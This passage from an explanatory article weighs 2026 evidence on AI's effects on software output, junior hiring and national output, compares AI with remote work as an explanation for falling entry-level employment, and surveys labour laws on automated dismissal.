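Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether anyone used the extra software. More new apps appeared from mid-2025 on three of the four marketplaces they examined, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of them, and a growing share of apps had hardly any users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may help most.

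He and colleagues had access to one such company, a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 per cent. Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same months reduced the estimated effect of AI to a 46 per cent increase. Two stricter methods gave even smaller estimates, one of them about 14 per cent, and neither was statistically significant by the usual standard.

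The company had nearly ideal conditions, with no limits on what staff could spend on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average. Spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses many defects.

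By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. Developers still chose what to build and took responsibility for it. AI would have passed the 50 per cent threshold at the company if writing code were the whole job, but the survey definition is unclear on whether AI has "replaced" a developer who now directs it instead of typing.

The effect on national output is harder to detect. If an industry that made up 3 per cent of the economy increased its output by 30 per cent, total output would rise by 0.9 per cent. Spread over several years, that rise would be hard to distinguish from growth with other causes. National accounts also count the construction of data centres as output, so a building boom can raise growth before AI has saved any labour.

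### The missing jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence of harm to workers comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how many of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service, for example, are highly exposed.

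Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as a 19 per cent gap, because a group that falls from 100 workers to 89 ends 19 per cent below one that grows from 100 to 110. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

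The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and occupations where people mostly use it as an aid did not show the same decline. Basic pay hardly changed, although the records exclude bonuses and shares.

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the exposed occupations. If these occupations had grown as fast as the others, total employment would have been at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 1.2 per cent, higher. Even this may be an overestimate, because some young people who couldn't get an exposed job probably took a less exposed one, which would raise employment in the less exposed occupations as well as lower it in the exposed ones. Failing to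 get a first job is a serious loss for a graduate, but the total effect is far less than half of all work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI is the cause. In a separate analysis, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | Estimated gap for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points | Standard error |
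|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Scope for working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Higher interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the result is compatible with no gap. Adjusting for education may not be appropriate, however, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect.

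Another reason for caution is that large firms and exposed occupations are overrepresented among ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in ADP's records but 2.2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. However, a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, finds in government employment records that more exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers in most sectors. It also finds some signs that the trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

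### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler think economists have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. New employees need supervision and learn partly by watching colleagues, both of which are harder when everyone works from home, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely ones that people can do from home, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

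Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires in occupations well above the average, compared with those well below it. When they included both factors, the effect of remote work remained but most of the effect of AI disappeared.

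The timing also favours their account. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT's release. This is a good argument about how the decline started, but it doesn't explain why the gap in ADP's records was still widening in 2026.

Jobs exposed to AI that can't easily be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, are a useful test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in these jobs too. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with ADP's records, and AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. The two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by position and work history. Their estimates of AI's share differ widely, which suggests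 that neither is secure.

The management scholar Peter Cappelli is unconvinced by either explanation. He told Fortune that Lambert and Schindler measure remote work only indirectly and AI use even less directly. From what he hears, AI is "mainly an excuse for layoffs and not hiring".

Unemployment figures for recent graduates don't show whether AI has reduced employment. Their unemployment rate was 5.7 per cent in June 2026, compared with 4.1 per cent for all workers, according to OPB. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that over three years unemployment rose both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. A weak market for new workers would explain that better than AI, though AI could still have made things worse for graduates in particular.

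### What each side expects next

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, so they would predict that the trends of 2026 will continue. Adoption would keep rising, people would remain responsible for checking and deciding, and finished output would grow much more slowly than the amount of code. Some entry-level jobs would disappear while employers created others.

People who expect AGI within a few years predict that AI will also take over reviewing and managing. Releases would then begin to catch up with commits, and the gap in employment would spread from 23-year-olds to experienced staff. There is a hint of this at the company that He and colleagues studied, which dealt with a shortage of human reviewers by having AI review most of the code. But they counted pull requests, so their results don't show whether customers received much more software.

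We can't tell from the present figures which view is right, because both sides expected them to be small. In their joint statement of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing figures like those of 2026 was 70 per cent if AI spreads slowly and 60 per cent if AGI is close. Someone who had considered the two equally likely should now lower the chance that AGI is close from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7)).

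Employment data is also a poor early warning of the scenario the AI Futures Project fears most, in which AI companies automate their own research before other firms have reorganised around AI. Employment could look normal until very late in that scenario. Over a longer period, it is a much better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly through the economy. That view would be hard to defend if experienced workers in exposed jobs began losing them in large numbers by 2028, with no recession to explain it.

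### What governments have done for workers

Most labour rules on AI govern how employers make decisions about people. In 2026 California put limits on firing decisions made by AI alone. Since 2018, the European Union's data-protection law has restricted important decisions made without human involvement. The EU also gave member countries until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules that allow only a person to dismiss a delivery rider or other platform worker.

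These rules make sense whatever happens with AGI, because software can already dismiss workers by mistake, and those workers need a person to appeal to. The European restriction is older than ChatGPT. But such rules do little about job losses, since a manager can still decide to replace ten workers with AI, and they do even less for graduates who were never hired.

Since March 2025, New York State has tried to find out how often this happens by asking employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. The question takes little effort to ask and would be worth asking even if the answer were usually no. But if Cappelli is right, some firms will blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Others may not want to admit that they are replacing people. The form also misses jobs that employers never advertise, which is how most of the gap in ADP's records arose.

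There is little sign that any law now in force was passed mainly because a government expected mass automation. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017, and larger ideas, such as a guaranteed income for workers replaced by AI, mostly remain proposals or small trials. Of the 684 US federal documents that Hung and colleagues counted, only seven had detailed measures on inequality and declining job quality.

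On the evidence of 2026, governments were right not to start paying for mass unemployment that hadn't happened. Doing so little to prepare is harder to defend, because support for unemployed workers takes a long time to set up. The right help for young workers also depends partly on why they are struggling to find work. Lambert and Schindler think that better management of remote staff could solve much of the problem they describe, but that more drastic measures would be needed if AI were the main cause. A subsidy for employers who train new staff would be useful in either case, because it would make young workers cheaper to hire.
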